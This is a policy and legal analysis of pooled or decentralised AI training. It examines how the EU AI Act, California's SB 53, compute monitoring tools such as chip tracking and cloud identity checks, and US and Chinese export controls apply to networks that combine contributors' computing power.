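An authorised representative could give the Commission somebody to deal with. According to Article 54 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, authorities may address the representative in addition to the provider or in its place. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the Commission's AI Office why. A network that wanted European customers might pay a firm to do this. But the representative needs a written mandate, so somebody must first be able to sign for the network. A network with no business in Europe also has little reason to appoint a representative.

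California's law would not cover the same run, which reaches only a fifth of the law's threshold. New York's law probably would not apply either, because it closely follows California's.

### Pooled training and the case against thresholds

Dean Ball argues in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay for his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that compute thresholds will not last. He wrote it after California's governor vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. His first objection, which applies wherever training takes place, is that compute gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more and smaller developers every year. Raising the threshold risks missing capable models, because developers also learn to get the same abilities from less compute. By Ball's account, models with 8 billion weights matched the original GPT-4 on key tests within 18 months. Models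 that reason at length before they answer further weaken the link between training compute and ability, since that reasoning uses compute after training.

The proposed "know your customer" rules would have covered only customers who used very large amounts of compute. Ball points out that such a rule gives "precise instructions" for avoiding it: divide a training run between three or four facilities, or many more, and stay under the limit at each. He mainly has companies with several data centres in mind and thinks training on a network like Folding@home is unlikely.

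Kryś and colleagues call this tactic compute structuring and agree that methods such as DiLoCo make it much more feasible, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. They also think customer checks are developing too slowly to prevent it.

Ball's argument about splitting training runs is strong against limits that apply to one facility or one customer. It is much weaker against the thresholds in the AI Act and SB 53, which cover all the computing power that went into a model. Splitting a run does not legally bring it below those thresholds, although it may help a developer conceal the total. A pooled network's total would be hard to conceal because the network recruits in public.

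No known pooled run has avoided a threshold by being pooled. Covenant-72B is below the higher thresholds because it was small, and would still have been below them if Covenant AI had trained it in a single data centre.

Thresholds can also be useful without being accurate. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and under the Act it can use other evidence to include a model below 10^25 FLOP or exempt one above it. Ball himself accepts thresholds as a temporary way to identify the largest companies' next models. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that thresholds are attractive because they let regulators concentrate on a few well-resourced companies and keep the burden off everyone else.

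But Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the AI Office has limited resources and needs a way to choose which models to examine. He also thinks regulators have probably relied on already knowing the leading companies. He wrote when growth in pre-training seemed to be ending, but frontier training runs have kept growing. His warning still applies to pooled training, because officials might easily overlook a capable model from an unfamiliar network if it fell just short of the threshold.

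Ball's point about efficiency is the hardest to answer, and Teutonic-I's lead over the much larger Covenant-72B gives it some support. The Commission can respond to efficiency gains by changing the EU's threshold or designating individual models. California has no similar power over a model below 10^26 operations. But by January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. That would be easier to verify for pooled networks that publish their model's size and training data than for many companies.

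### Regulating developers instead of models

If a compute threshold is only a rough way of identifying a few large companies, legislators could regulate those companies directly. A company could then no longer escape its duties by training more efficiently or by moving computation from training to use. Much of what SB 53 requires, such as managing the internal use of models, securing unreleased weights and protecting whistle-blowers, already concerns how an organisation behaves. California and New York partly do this, using compute to decide who is a frontier developer and revenue to decide which frontier developers owe the heavier duties.

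This approach assumes an organisation with accounts and staff. A pooled network may have no revenue and no employees, even if its members have contributed compute worth tens of millions of dollars. The California Legislature recognised part of the problem in its findings for SB 53, where it accepted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

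Legislators could replace the revenue test with one based on spending on compute, but that would not settle whom the regulator should hold responsible. A spending test would cover start-ups that have raised a lot of money but sold little, and regulators could see on a blockchain how much a token-based network had paid its contributors.

They could instead put the duties on whoever directs a large run, regardless of what that person or company earns. This rule would work for Covenant AI, Pluralis and Prime Intellect. Its main drawback is that it rewards concealment, since organisers could avoid the duties by staying anonymous. Ball fears something similar from AI regulation in general, which he compares to a "War on Drugs" that drives development out of sight. But an anonymous organiser cannot easily sign contracts, raise money or win customers, so most companies would probably accept the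 duties, though someone who set out to avoid the law would not.

### What each party could actually do

A legal duty is of little use if the person who owes it lacks the information or the power to perform it.

| Party | Could do | Could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Estimate the compute, notify authorities, describe the design and chosen data, test saved copies | Know what extra data contributors used, or recall open weights |
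| Validators | Test the model during training, keep records of accepted work, reject suspect updates | Describe all the training data or control the release |
| Contributors | Record their own data, stop taking part | Assess the whole model if they hold only one stage |
| Host of the weights | Check who uploaded the files, ask for documentation, remove its copy | Explain the training or remove copies elsewhere |
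| Deployer | Test and monitor its own service, limit its uses, report incidents | Control other copies or reconstruct the training records |

The Commission is right to start with the coordinator, which can do most of what the AI Act requires. Validators could do more than current laws require. In a system like Gauntlet, they already run the model on samples of text every round, and they could also run safety tests on it periodically. They would need suitable tests and the expertise to interpret them, and their results might differ. A duty to keep records and report warning signs seems realistic, but full responsibility for the model would not be, because a validator may know nothing about how the organisers chose the data or plan to release the weights.

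A site that hosts model weights has few duties under the current AI Act. The Act's definition of a distributor covers those who supply AI systems, meaning complete products such as chatbots, and does not mention models. A deployer is likewise someone who uses a system. A company that builds a chatbot on an open model takes on a provider's duties for the chatbot, but whoever released the model normally keeps the duties for the model itself.

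The European Commission recognises two situations in which a provider's duties can pass to somebody else. If the original developer clearly ruled out use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider. Someone who modifies a model also becomes the provider of the modified version if the extra training uses more than a third of the original compute. For the hypothetical run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a third would be 14 times the total compute used to train Covenant-72B, so hardly anyone who adapted the model would become a provider.

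The one-third rule also works poorly for a contest like Teutonic's, in which 203 successive winners improved the same model. If each winner added only a little compute, none would become the model's provider by modifying it, even if their combined additions exceeded one third. The Commission would have to treat the contest as a collaboration and hold its organisers responsible as coordinators.

Neither situation covers an anonymous network whose organisers say nothing about the EU. The organisers remain the provider even if nobody can find them, and a European company could build a product on the model without taking over their duties. Legislators could close this gap by transferring some duties to the first identifiable company that offers the model commercially in the EU. That company could test the model and report incidents, but it could not describe training data it had never seen. The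 rule would also make businesses more reluctant to use models, including harmless ones, from untraceable developers.

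## Monitoring pooled training through data centres, cloud accounts and chips

An authority can enforce the duties in AI law only if it learns of a large training run in time and finds out who is taking part. It could watch for large data centres, ask cloud companies about their customers, or track chips. Researchers designed most of these tools to detect secretive developers. A pooled network that recruits strangers poses a different problem because its training run is publicly visible, but hardly anyone knows who owns each machine.

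### Noticing a run and naming its members

An open network has to advertise for members, so an official could have found the Covenant-72B run and estimated its size in an afternoon. Pooled runs may be harder to find than the known cases suggest, because a run that a closed group kept secret would not be among them. A few companies that already knew one another could combine their machines without advertising, and an authority would then have to look for their run as it would for any other secret project.

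Identifying the members of an open network is much harder. Blockchain identifiers are not names, so an authority would learn more from the services that contributors had to use. Each contributor to Covenant-72B uploaded updates to its own Cloudflare account, and Cloudflare presumably has the billing details. Anyone who rented the eight B200 chips also gave a name to a cloud company. In the Pluralis-8B run, every machine had to contact the company's gatekeeper server, which could record its internet address, and an internet provider can usually match an address to a subscriber.

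Each such request needs a legal basis, often in another country, and may produce only one name. Asking the coordinator first for everything it knows takes less work.

### Large sites

Large data centres can be detected by their electricity use. Ansari describes how inspectors could use a site's consumption to roughly estimate its FLOP, and how they could find undeclared sites by their heat in infrared images. He considers power monitoring ready for coarse detection. But inspectors cannot tell from a meter whether a site is training AI or running climate models or financial simulations, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

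Power use also quickly becomes a weaker signal as sites get smaller. Training BLOOM, an open language model, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, less than a hundredth of what 20,000 H100s draw. By the same estimate, eight H100s draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home car charger. A Covenant-72B node used eight newer chips, which need somewhat more, while most of the machines in the Pluralis run had gaming cards. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires only data centres of 500 kilowatts or more to report their energy use.

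Cluster registration would require owners to declare any group of chips above a set capacity. The United States has had no such rule since the Trump administration revoked Executive Order 14110. The EU's AI Act does not require cluster registration either, because its duties apply to models. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that rules based on cluster size alone would not reliably catch training split across clusters.

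Registration would work better against a single owner with many small sites if the owner had to count them together. Transformer reports that Heim and Pilz, responding to fears about training runs spread across many sites, say governments could track big companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up. But Transformer adds that reinforcement learning needs less frequent updates between chips, so companies that rely on it more heavily may need fewer large buildings and new cables, leaving less for anyone to see.

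### Cloud accounts

Cloud companies already record which chips a customer rents, for how long, how the chips are connected, and how much power and network traffic they use. They need this information for billing and fraud detection. An authority could learn a lot about a large customer from these records without reading any code or training data. Ansari rates this as possible today, though each company can monitor only its own customers, and none can monitor privately owned hardware.

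Software can also infer from these records what kind of job a customer is running. When customers were not trying to mislead it, it identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But if training runs are rare, most of the jobs it flags could be something else. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's 100,000 jobs are training runs, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It would flag 950 training runs and 4,950 other jobs. A flag could help an official decide whom to ask, but it could not prove that a customer was training a model. Accuracy also falls when a run is spread over several providers, and nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who try to mislead it.

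Identity checks would go further by requiring the provider to establish who owns and runs the customer's company and what the computing is for. Ansari describes a proposal in which providers also add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold.

Such warnings would not identify the members of a pooled network. Someone who rented a Covenant-72B node for the entire run would have used about 17,000 chip-hours. At the same efficiency, reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about 6 million chip-hours, so this customer would have reached 0.3% of it. The customer would also have done nothing wrong. Identity checks are more useful once an authority has found an account and wants to know who holds it.

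Executive Order 14110 also required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Since the order was revoked, most of the pressure to do so has come from export controls. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires overseas data centres to get an American licence before they supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The data centres can hardly comply without knowing who their customers are.

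Nvidia asks neoclouds, firms that specialise in renting out graphics processors (GPUs), to name their customers before it allocates any chips, according to a report by The Information relayed in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia has not published these requirements. They may help it find forbidden customers, but a student in Germany who rents a machine to earn tokens would raise no concern.

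### Splitting work to stay under a limit

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to break up a deposit to avoid the report. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, liken this to compute structuring, in which a developer splits a training run among several providers. Each provider sees an unremarkable customer and cannot calculate the total computing power used, on which the risk depends.

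Seferis and Fist are optimistic about monitoring pooled training. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, and that each one verifies its customers and reports large jobs to a central body. The reports could use coded identifiers instead of names. The central body would look for jobs that are part of the same training run and add up their computing power.

Seferis and Fist do not expect to make evasion impossible. A typical frontier run takes about 100 days, and they assume a developer would accept 18 months at most. If detection forced an evader to take three years or more, the model would be out of date when it was finished, which they count as "effectively safe".

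Seferis and Fist's case is persuasive when applied to a single developer who has to rent the computing power for a frontier model. It is weaker for pooled training, because far more companies can rent out eight chips than can host a frontier run, and people who own their machines don't rent from a provider at all. The central body also does not exist. Seferis and Fist consider it technically easy to set up but politically difficult, since the United States, the EU and China would have to cooperate.

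Not every pooled run is a case of structuring, which in banking law means splitting a transaction with the intention of avoiding a report. The same test of intention could separate honest organisers from evaders. Legislators could require the coordinator of a large run to declare its total computing power, and make it an offence to divide a run to escape that duty. Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 appears to make such splitting an offence in itself. These rules would place little burden on honest organisers, though they would not help an authority find dishonest ones.

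### Finding out where a chip is

A chip registry would list each advanced chip with its owner and location, and owners would update the entry when they sold or moved the chip. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects it to be considerably easier to track new chips than to find those already sold, because few factories make advanced chips. An international registry is still a proposal.

A registry is no better than its updates, so some proposals would have chips confirm their own location. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the message has to go there and back, so:

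maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away. If the owner says the chip is in Singapore and a server there gets a reply that quickly, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of distance, since cables take detours and network equipment adds delays. Servers in several places can narrow the area further.

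Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that this method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which corresponds to about a third of a millisecond. That accuracy is easily enough to tell two countries apart in most cases, but not two neighbouring data centres.

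The chip must also prove that it sent the reply itself. Among Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, only the two newest generations can do this, using a cryptographically signed report. Well-resourced adversaries might still be able to make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

The United States is close to making some form of chip tracking compulsory. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In early December, the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century. The defence bill's text, released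 on 8 December, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote within days, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*.

The Chip Security Act may require less than its name suggests. Under the version that the committee passed, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips exported or transferred abroad. Timed messages are only one option. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also lists periodic audits at the owner's site and certificates from American companies that keep control of the chips. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that owners could prepare for inspections held at regular intervals. This seems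 right, but the Commerce Department could make the visits unannounced.

Chipmakers' American trade association called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this".

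Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster. On 30 November it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool estimates a GPU's location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). It already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which probably provide only one or two per cent of the world's AI computing power.

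For pooled training, the Act has large gaps. It covers chips that leave the United States, but most AI computing power stays there. It also does little about chips already abroad. A draft from the House Rules Committee (August 2025) required the feature only before a chip was exported or changed hands in a foreign country, so a chip that stayed with its present owner would not need it. Nvidia also did not build its tool to track gaming cards, which did most of the computing in the Pluralis run.

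If the world's AI computing capacity keeps doubling every nine months, the chips in use today will make up about 6% of it in three years. But a determined group would need only a small share. At the efficiency of the Pluralis network, a training run of 10^25 FLOP over 100 days would take about 5,000 H100s, or 0.03% of the stock that Epoch AI counted in late 2025.

A chip's location also does not show who is using it or for what, and the members of an open network may lawfully be almost anywhere. Location checks combined with a registry would be much more helpful against a single owner with many small sites, because an authority could add up the chips in that owner's name.

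### Chips that limit their own use

Some researchers want to build enforcement into the chips. Under a time-limited licence, a chip would work fully only while it held a valid signed permission, which its owner would have to renew. If the owner refused inspection, an authority could withhold renewal instead of having to find and seize the hardware.

Ansari compares several designs that could meter a chip's work and enforce such a licence. One spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each counting down an allowance as the chip computes. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another puts a separate guard processor between the chip and the outside world, inside a sealed case. This is easier to protect, but enforcement depends on a single component, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. The cheapest option is to adapt counters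 that H100s already have. Ansari considers it the weakest, because engineers designed those counters to find faults rather than resist tampering.

A reliable meter would be useful because nobody in a pooled run can see exactly how much work each node does. It would still have to separate work for the network from the owner's other uses of the chip.

No working prototypes of the chips exist. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers started now, the chips would become widespread in mid-2032 at the earliest. Pooled runs would catch up with the frontier at about the same time if they returned to their old growth rate.

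Nvidia opposes any remote off-switch because hackers could use it too. Its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to a statement quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Part of this objection concerns secret features, which a licensing system could avoid by making its design public. Hacking would still be a risk, since anyone who stole the signing keys or broke the renewal system might be able to disable a great many chips at once, including those in hospitals and banks. None of the methods named in the drafts of the Chip Security Act can switch a chip off.

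Another proposal would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with chips on an approved list, so that buyers could not combine chips into a supercomputer. This would restrict the size of each node in a pooled run but not the traffic between nodes, which uses ordinary internet connections. Kryś and colleagues suggest paying more attention to each server's internal networking equipment and memory speed.

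| Tool | Status in December 2026 | Public token network | Volunteer network | One owner, many small sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power meters and satellite images | In use, though rarely to find AI training | Little, unless a node is very large | Nothing | The larger sites |
| Cluster registration | American rule revoked in 2025 | Nothing about small nodes | Nothing | The total, if owners must add up their sites |
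| Cloud identity checks | Mostly driven by export controls | Names of members who rent | Few names, as many own their machines | The customer, if providers share records |
| Chip registry and location checks | Tracking rules in the defence bill | Owners of newer data-centre chips, but not who joined | Almost nothing about gaming cards | Most of the owner's newer chips |
| Metering and time-limited licences | No working prototypes | Work done by each new chip | Nothing about existing cards | Total work, if someone combines the readings |
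| Limits on connections | Proposal | Nothing, but would limit each node's size | Nothing | Nothing, but would limit each site's size |

### Combining the tools

Since each tool misses so much, researchers propose using several together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six layers of verification. One consists of security features in the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The layers are largely independent, so somebody who defeats one still has to get past the others. If each of three independent checks had an even chance of exposing a secret run, at least one would expose it seven times out of eight.

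Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of high-end chips. A single owner could run such a project across many small sites. Whistleblowers would be a serious threat to it because it needs staff who know what the machines are doing, and a reward would give those staff a reason to risk their careers. An open network has fewer secrets for members to reveal, though a member might know who is behind an identifier, or that the organisers have understated the size of the run.

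Rahman recommends combining whistleblowing with chip tracking, forensic accounting, and limits on a cluster's memory as well as its computing power. At Covenant-72B's cost per operation, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $38 million, and spending that much usually leaves invoices and bank transfers that accountants could find. A token network's payments are on a public blockchain. But volunteers receive no payments that an accountant could trace, and Barnett notes that smuggled chips may not appear in any formal records.

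A memory limit is better suited to pooled training than a limit on computing power alone. Each Covenant-72B node had to hold about 1.2 terabytes of working data, so a memory limit could cover a node even though it had only eight chips. The limit would be less effective for networks that divide the model among their members, as Pluralis did. It would also require many universities and small companies to register equipment they use for other purposes.

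Inspectors could visit registered sites and check the chips there against the registry. They could not realistically visit hundreds of homes, and most legal systems would rightly make that difficult. They would learn more about a pooled run from the coordinator's code, admission records and saved copies of the model.

A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025) would go much further. As Barnett summarises it, governments would ban training above a set amount of compute and move every large enough cluster into monitored data centres. Only those centres would receive new AI chips. Governments would also restrict research that weakens the system, including research on distributed training, and let other countries verify their compliance.

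This would restrict pooled networks slowly but effectively, because their larger nodes would have to move into monitored sites and the remaining members would be left with ageing or consumer hardware. One serious drawback is that rival governments would have to admit each other's inspectors, possibly even to military sites. Another is that the limits on research could stop work on methods like DiLoCo, which ordinary companies want for linking their own data centres.

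Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests further steps in case split training still escaped detection. Governments could monitor smaller clusters, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or assign the search to intelligence agencies. He acknowledges that monitoring smaller clusters would be more intrusive and that competent adversaries might evade the traffic monitoring. For an open network, such surveillance would mostly find runs that the organisers had already made public. It would also be hard to justify for runs like those completed so far, since even the largest were far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

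### Whether this means controlling all computing

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects this approach in *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025). He regards AI as an application of ordinary networked computing, so in his view a government that tries to govern AI through compute will end up trying to control all computing. Pooled training seems to support his view, because the same graphics card can run a game in the afternoon and train part of a language model overnight, and any hardware rule that covers the training will also affect the gaming.

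Defenders of compute governance can reply that the rules do not need to cover every graphics card. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a rule that applies only to those sites leaves nearly all computer owners alone. Sastry and colleagues wanted to exempt consumer hardware partly for this reason. Cloud companies can also report a customer's chip-hours without looking at the customer's work. This reply is good as long as dangerous models need far more compute than people can pool from small machines.

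Monitoring compute may not keep working. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest of those rates, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^22 in five years, which is between the totals for Pluralis-8B and INTELLECT-1. Governments that wanted to keep controlling that ability through compute would have to monitor ever smaller groups of machines, much as Mueller predicts. Barnett accepts that compute governance would probably become infeasible at some point, for instance if a single gaming card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

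Long before then, a government would have to decide how far to extend its monitoring beyond data-centre chips. It could monitor only those chips, hold the organisers of pooled runs to their duties, and accept that some capable models will be trained on machines it does not monitor. Kryś and colleagues call for more research on how societies can withstand the spread of such models. That research would be useful whether or not the monitoring worked.

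## Applying export controls and sanctions to contributed computing power

The United States no longer makes companies report large clusters, but it still restricts where advanced AI chips may go and who may use them remotely. A pooled run can therefore break American export law even if it is far too small to reach the upper thresholds in AI law. Chips, remote use of chips, technical knowledge and model weights may all cross a border during a run, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) treat each differently. Sanctions separately restrict who may be paid or helped.

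### Chips

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of advanced chips. It rates them by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The B200, which Covenant-72B's nodes used, has a TPP of about 36,000.

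Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse applications to send such chips to China. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as the H200. The exporter must certify that shipments of the product to China and Macau will be no more than half of those to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely. BIS still presumes refusal if the chips come from a third country or if the buyer is a Chinese company's office abroad. The B200 exceeds the new policy's performance limit, and Congress is moving to ban sales of chips of its generation to China.

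Since 19 November 2026, exporters have also needed a licence to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

Most gaming cards are exempt from these export controls, but the exemption ends at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 is slightly above that, so the company made a slower version for China. A volunteer network can therefore include a few machines that their owners could not freely ship abroad.

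The exporter of a chip is usually the seller, or a contributor who moves a server to another country. Joining a pooled run doesn't move any hardware, so someone in Germany who lawfully bought eight chips does not export them by connecting them to a run that people in Brazil and Japan have also joined.

### Remote use of chips

For many years American export law did not cover computing power supplied over a network. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took this view of grid and cloud computing in 2009 and repeated it in 2014. Grid computing is an older name for combining machines in many places, so the opinion fit pooled networks well. The bureau counted letting people abroad download software as an export, but not letting them use it on an American server. A Chinese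 company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that would have required a licence to ship to it in China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of that gap on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, or transfer them within a foreign country, if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a lot of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

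A lot of computing power means more than 12 million TPP in total. That takes 334 B200s (42 eight-chip nodes) or 758 H200s (95 nodes). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

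The duty can also arise long after the sale. If a data centre bought its chips to serve a local bank and later starts serving a Chinese company above the limit, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing this have until 17 February 2027 to get one. BIS makes claims about the legality of earlier services to Chinese companies, but Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable.

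BIS wrote the rule with rented data centres in mind, so it is awkward to apply to a pooled network. The contributors supply computing power, and the coordinator, who decides what the machines work on, is the closest equivalent to a customer. If the coordinator is a Chinese company, the network is clearly working for a customer that the rule covers. If the coordinator is Swiss and some contributors are Chinese, the Chinese contributors are suppliers, and the rule does not restrict buying computing power from China.

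In a run like Covenant-72B, each node downloads everyone's updates every round, so a laboratory in Beijing that lends eight chips also receives a model trained by 20 nodes. BIS could call this indirect access to the other nodes' computing power. That interpretation seems too broad, because the laboratory cannot tell those nodes what to compute, and it would also mean that anyone who downloads an open model has access to the computers that trained it. BIS would have a stronger argument if the laboratory had chosen the training data or could run its own jobs on the network.

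A network with no company behind it has no headquarters to check. BIS expects suppliers to investigate direct and indirect ownership, and for a token network that could mean tracing the largest token holders. A Chinese investor with many tokens might control the network without appearing in any company register.

The size test raises a similar difficulty. A node with eight B200s has a combined TPP of 288,000, only 2.4% of the limit. The nodes that submitted updates in an average round of Covenant-72B had a combined TPP of about 7 million, which is also below the limit. A larger network would exceed it only if its nodes counted as linked data centres. The nodes do share resources and replicate data, but each Covenant-72B node worked on its own text and different people owned the machines, so it is harder to argue that they formed "a unified whole". Pluralis's network fits the definition better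 because the company's server assigned each machine to a stage of the model.

The rule is more likely to matter in Gensyn's marketplace than in a joint training run. Gensyn reported computing power equal to 5,000 H100s when the marketplace opened, or about 79 million TPP. A Chinese company that rented 16% of that power from outside the United States could exceed the limit if the machines used controlled chips and counted as linked. Each owner might know only that a stranger had sent a job. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an owner could not safely ignore an announcement that the job came from Beijing. But an owner without such a warning may lack the knowledge that triggers the rule.

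### Technical knowledge and model weights

Contributors also exchange training code, instructions and advice. Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes published technology and software. Something counts as published once the public can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on an open website is enough. An American can therefore post code for a better compression method for a pooled run on a public site without a licence, even if someone in Shanghai downloads it.

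The exclusion does not cover private help. Suppose an American engineer uses a closed chat to help a Chinese contributor fix training software. Ordinary knowledge about training language models is not on the American list of controlled technology, so the engineer would normally need a licence only if the help went to an embargoed country, a listed party or a forbidden use such as weapons development. Unpublished technology for designing or making advanced chips, however, is on the list. A good rule for organisers is to publish their instructions before sending them to contributors abroad.

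Model weights almost became subject to their own export control. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a worldwide licence requirement that the outgoing Biden administration announced in January 2025 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the administration also added a foreign direct product rule for these weights. Such rules extend American control to things made abroad with American technology, so a model trained in Europe on Nvidia chips could have needed an American licence.

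The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that the rescission also removed the entry for model weights. Closed weights therefore no longer have their own export control, though the general rules on embargoed countries, listed parties and military uses still apply.

The abandoned rule would have had no effect on any known pooled run, because it did not cover models with open weights and all of those runs were far too small. It would have mattered for a network like the one Long proposes, where the weights stay secret and each machine holds part of the model. If training such a model had taken more than 10^26 operations, every transfer of a part from an American machine to one abroad might have been an export. The network would have had to check the location of each new participant's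 machine and obtain a licence for any destination without an exemption.

A pooled run also produces weights that nobody has published yet. Covenant-72B's contributors uploaded an update every round from their own storage accounts, so a contributor in Texas would have been the exporter of that update if the EAR covered it. The updates were arguably already public, since anyone could join the run and read them, but joining required registration and costly hardware, and a court might require easier access before treating them as public. This rarely matters at present because there is no special control on weights, but it would matter again if Congress or BIS brought one back.

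### China's draft controls

China also has export controls, so a run with Chinese contributors may have to satisfy two governments. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that on 16 October the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, an app or a programming interface.

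The Chinese draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports of other listed technology. The American exclusion is broader because it lets people publish most technology for the first time without permission, while the first release of a listed technology under the Chinese draft apparently still needs a simplified license. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026).

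For a Chinese contributor who runs someone else's public code, the draft probably changes little. It is a bigger problem for a Chinese coordinator, which would send its model to machines abroad from the first round, months before any formal release. The coordinator could try to avoid this by publishing the design and untrained weights first, but the trained weights would still be new. The ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable, so the draft's effect depends largely on which models and methods the final list covers.

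### A run across four countries

Suppose a network has 90 nodes of eight chips each. The 30 nodes in the United States and the 30 in Singapore use B200s, and the 30 in China use H200s. A Swiss company with no Chinese owners coordinates the training run and publishes the code at the start and the weights at the end. The nodes have about 8.6 million TPP in the United States, 8.6 million in Singapore and 3.8 million in China, or about 21 million in total. The whole network therefore passes the limit of 12 million, although no single country's nodes do.

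| Step | American licence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An American buys B200s and uses them at home | Not needed | Nothing leaves the country |
| A dealer ships B200s to a Singaporean company | Needed | Singapore is one of the five added countries |
| A dealer ships B200s to an American company's Singapore office | Not needed | Exempt, provided the exporter files reports |
| A dealer ships H200s from the United States to China | Needed | BIS reviews each case |
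| A Singaporean owner sends H200s on to China | Needed | BIS presumes refusal |
| American and Singaporean nodes train the Swiss company's model | Not needed | The customer is not Chinese |
| Chinese nodes compute for the Swiss company | Unclear | The chips' export licences may limit whom they serve |
| Nodes exchange unpublished updates | Probably not needed | No special control on weights remains |
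| The Swiss company publishes the code and weights | Not needed | Published technology is outside the rules |

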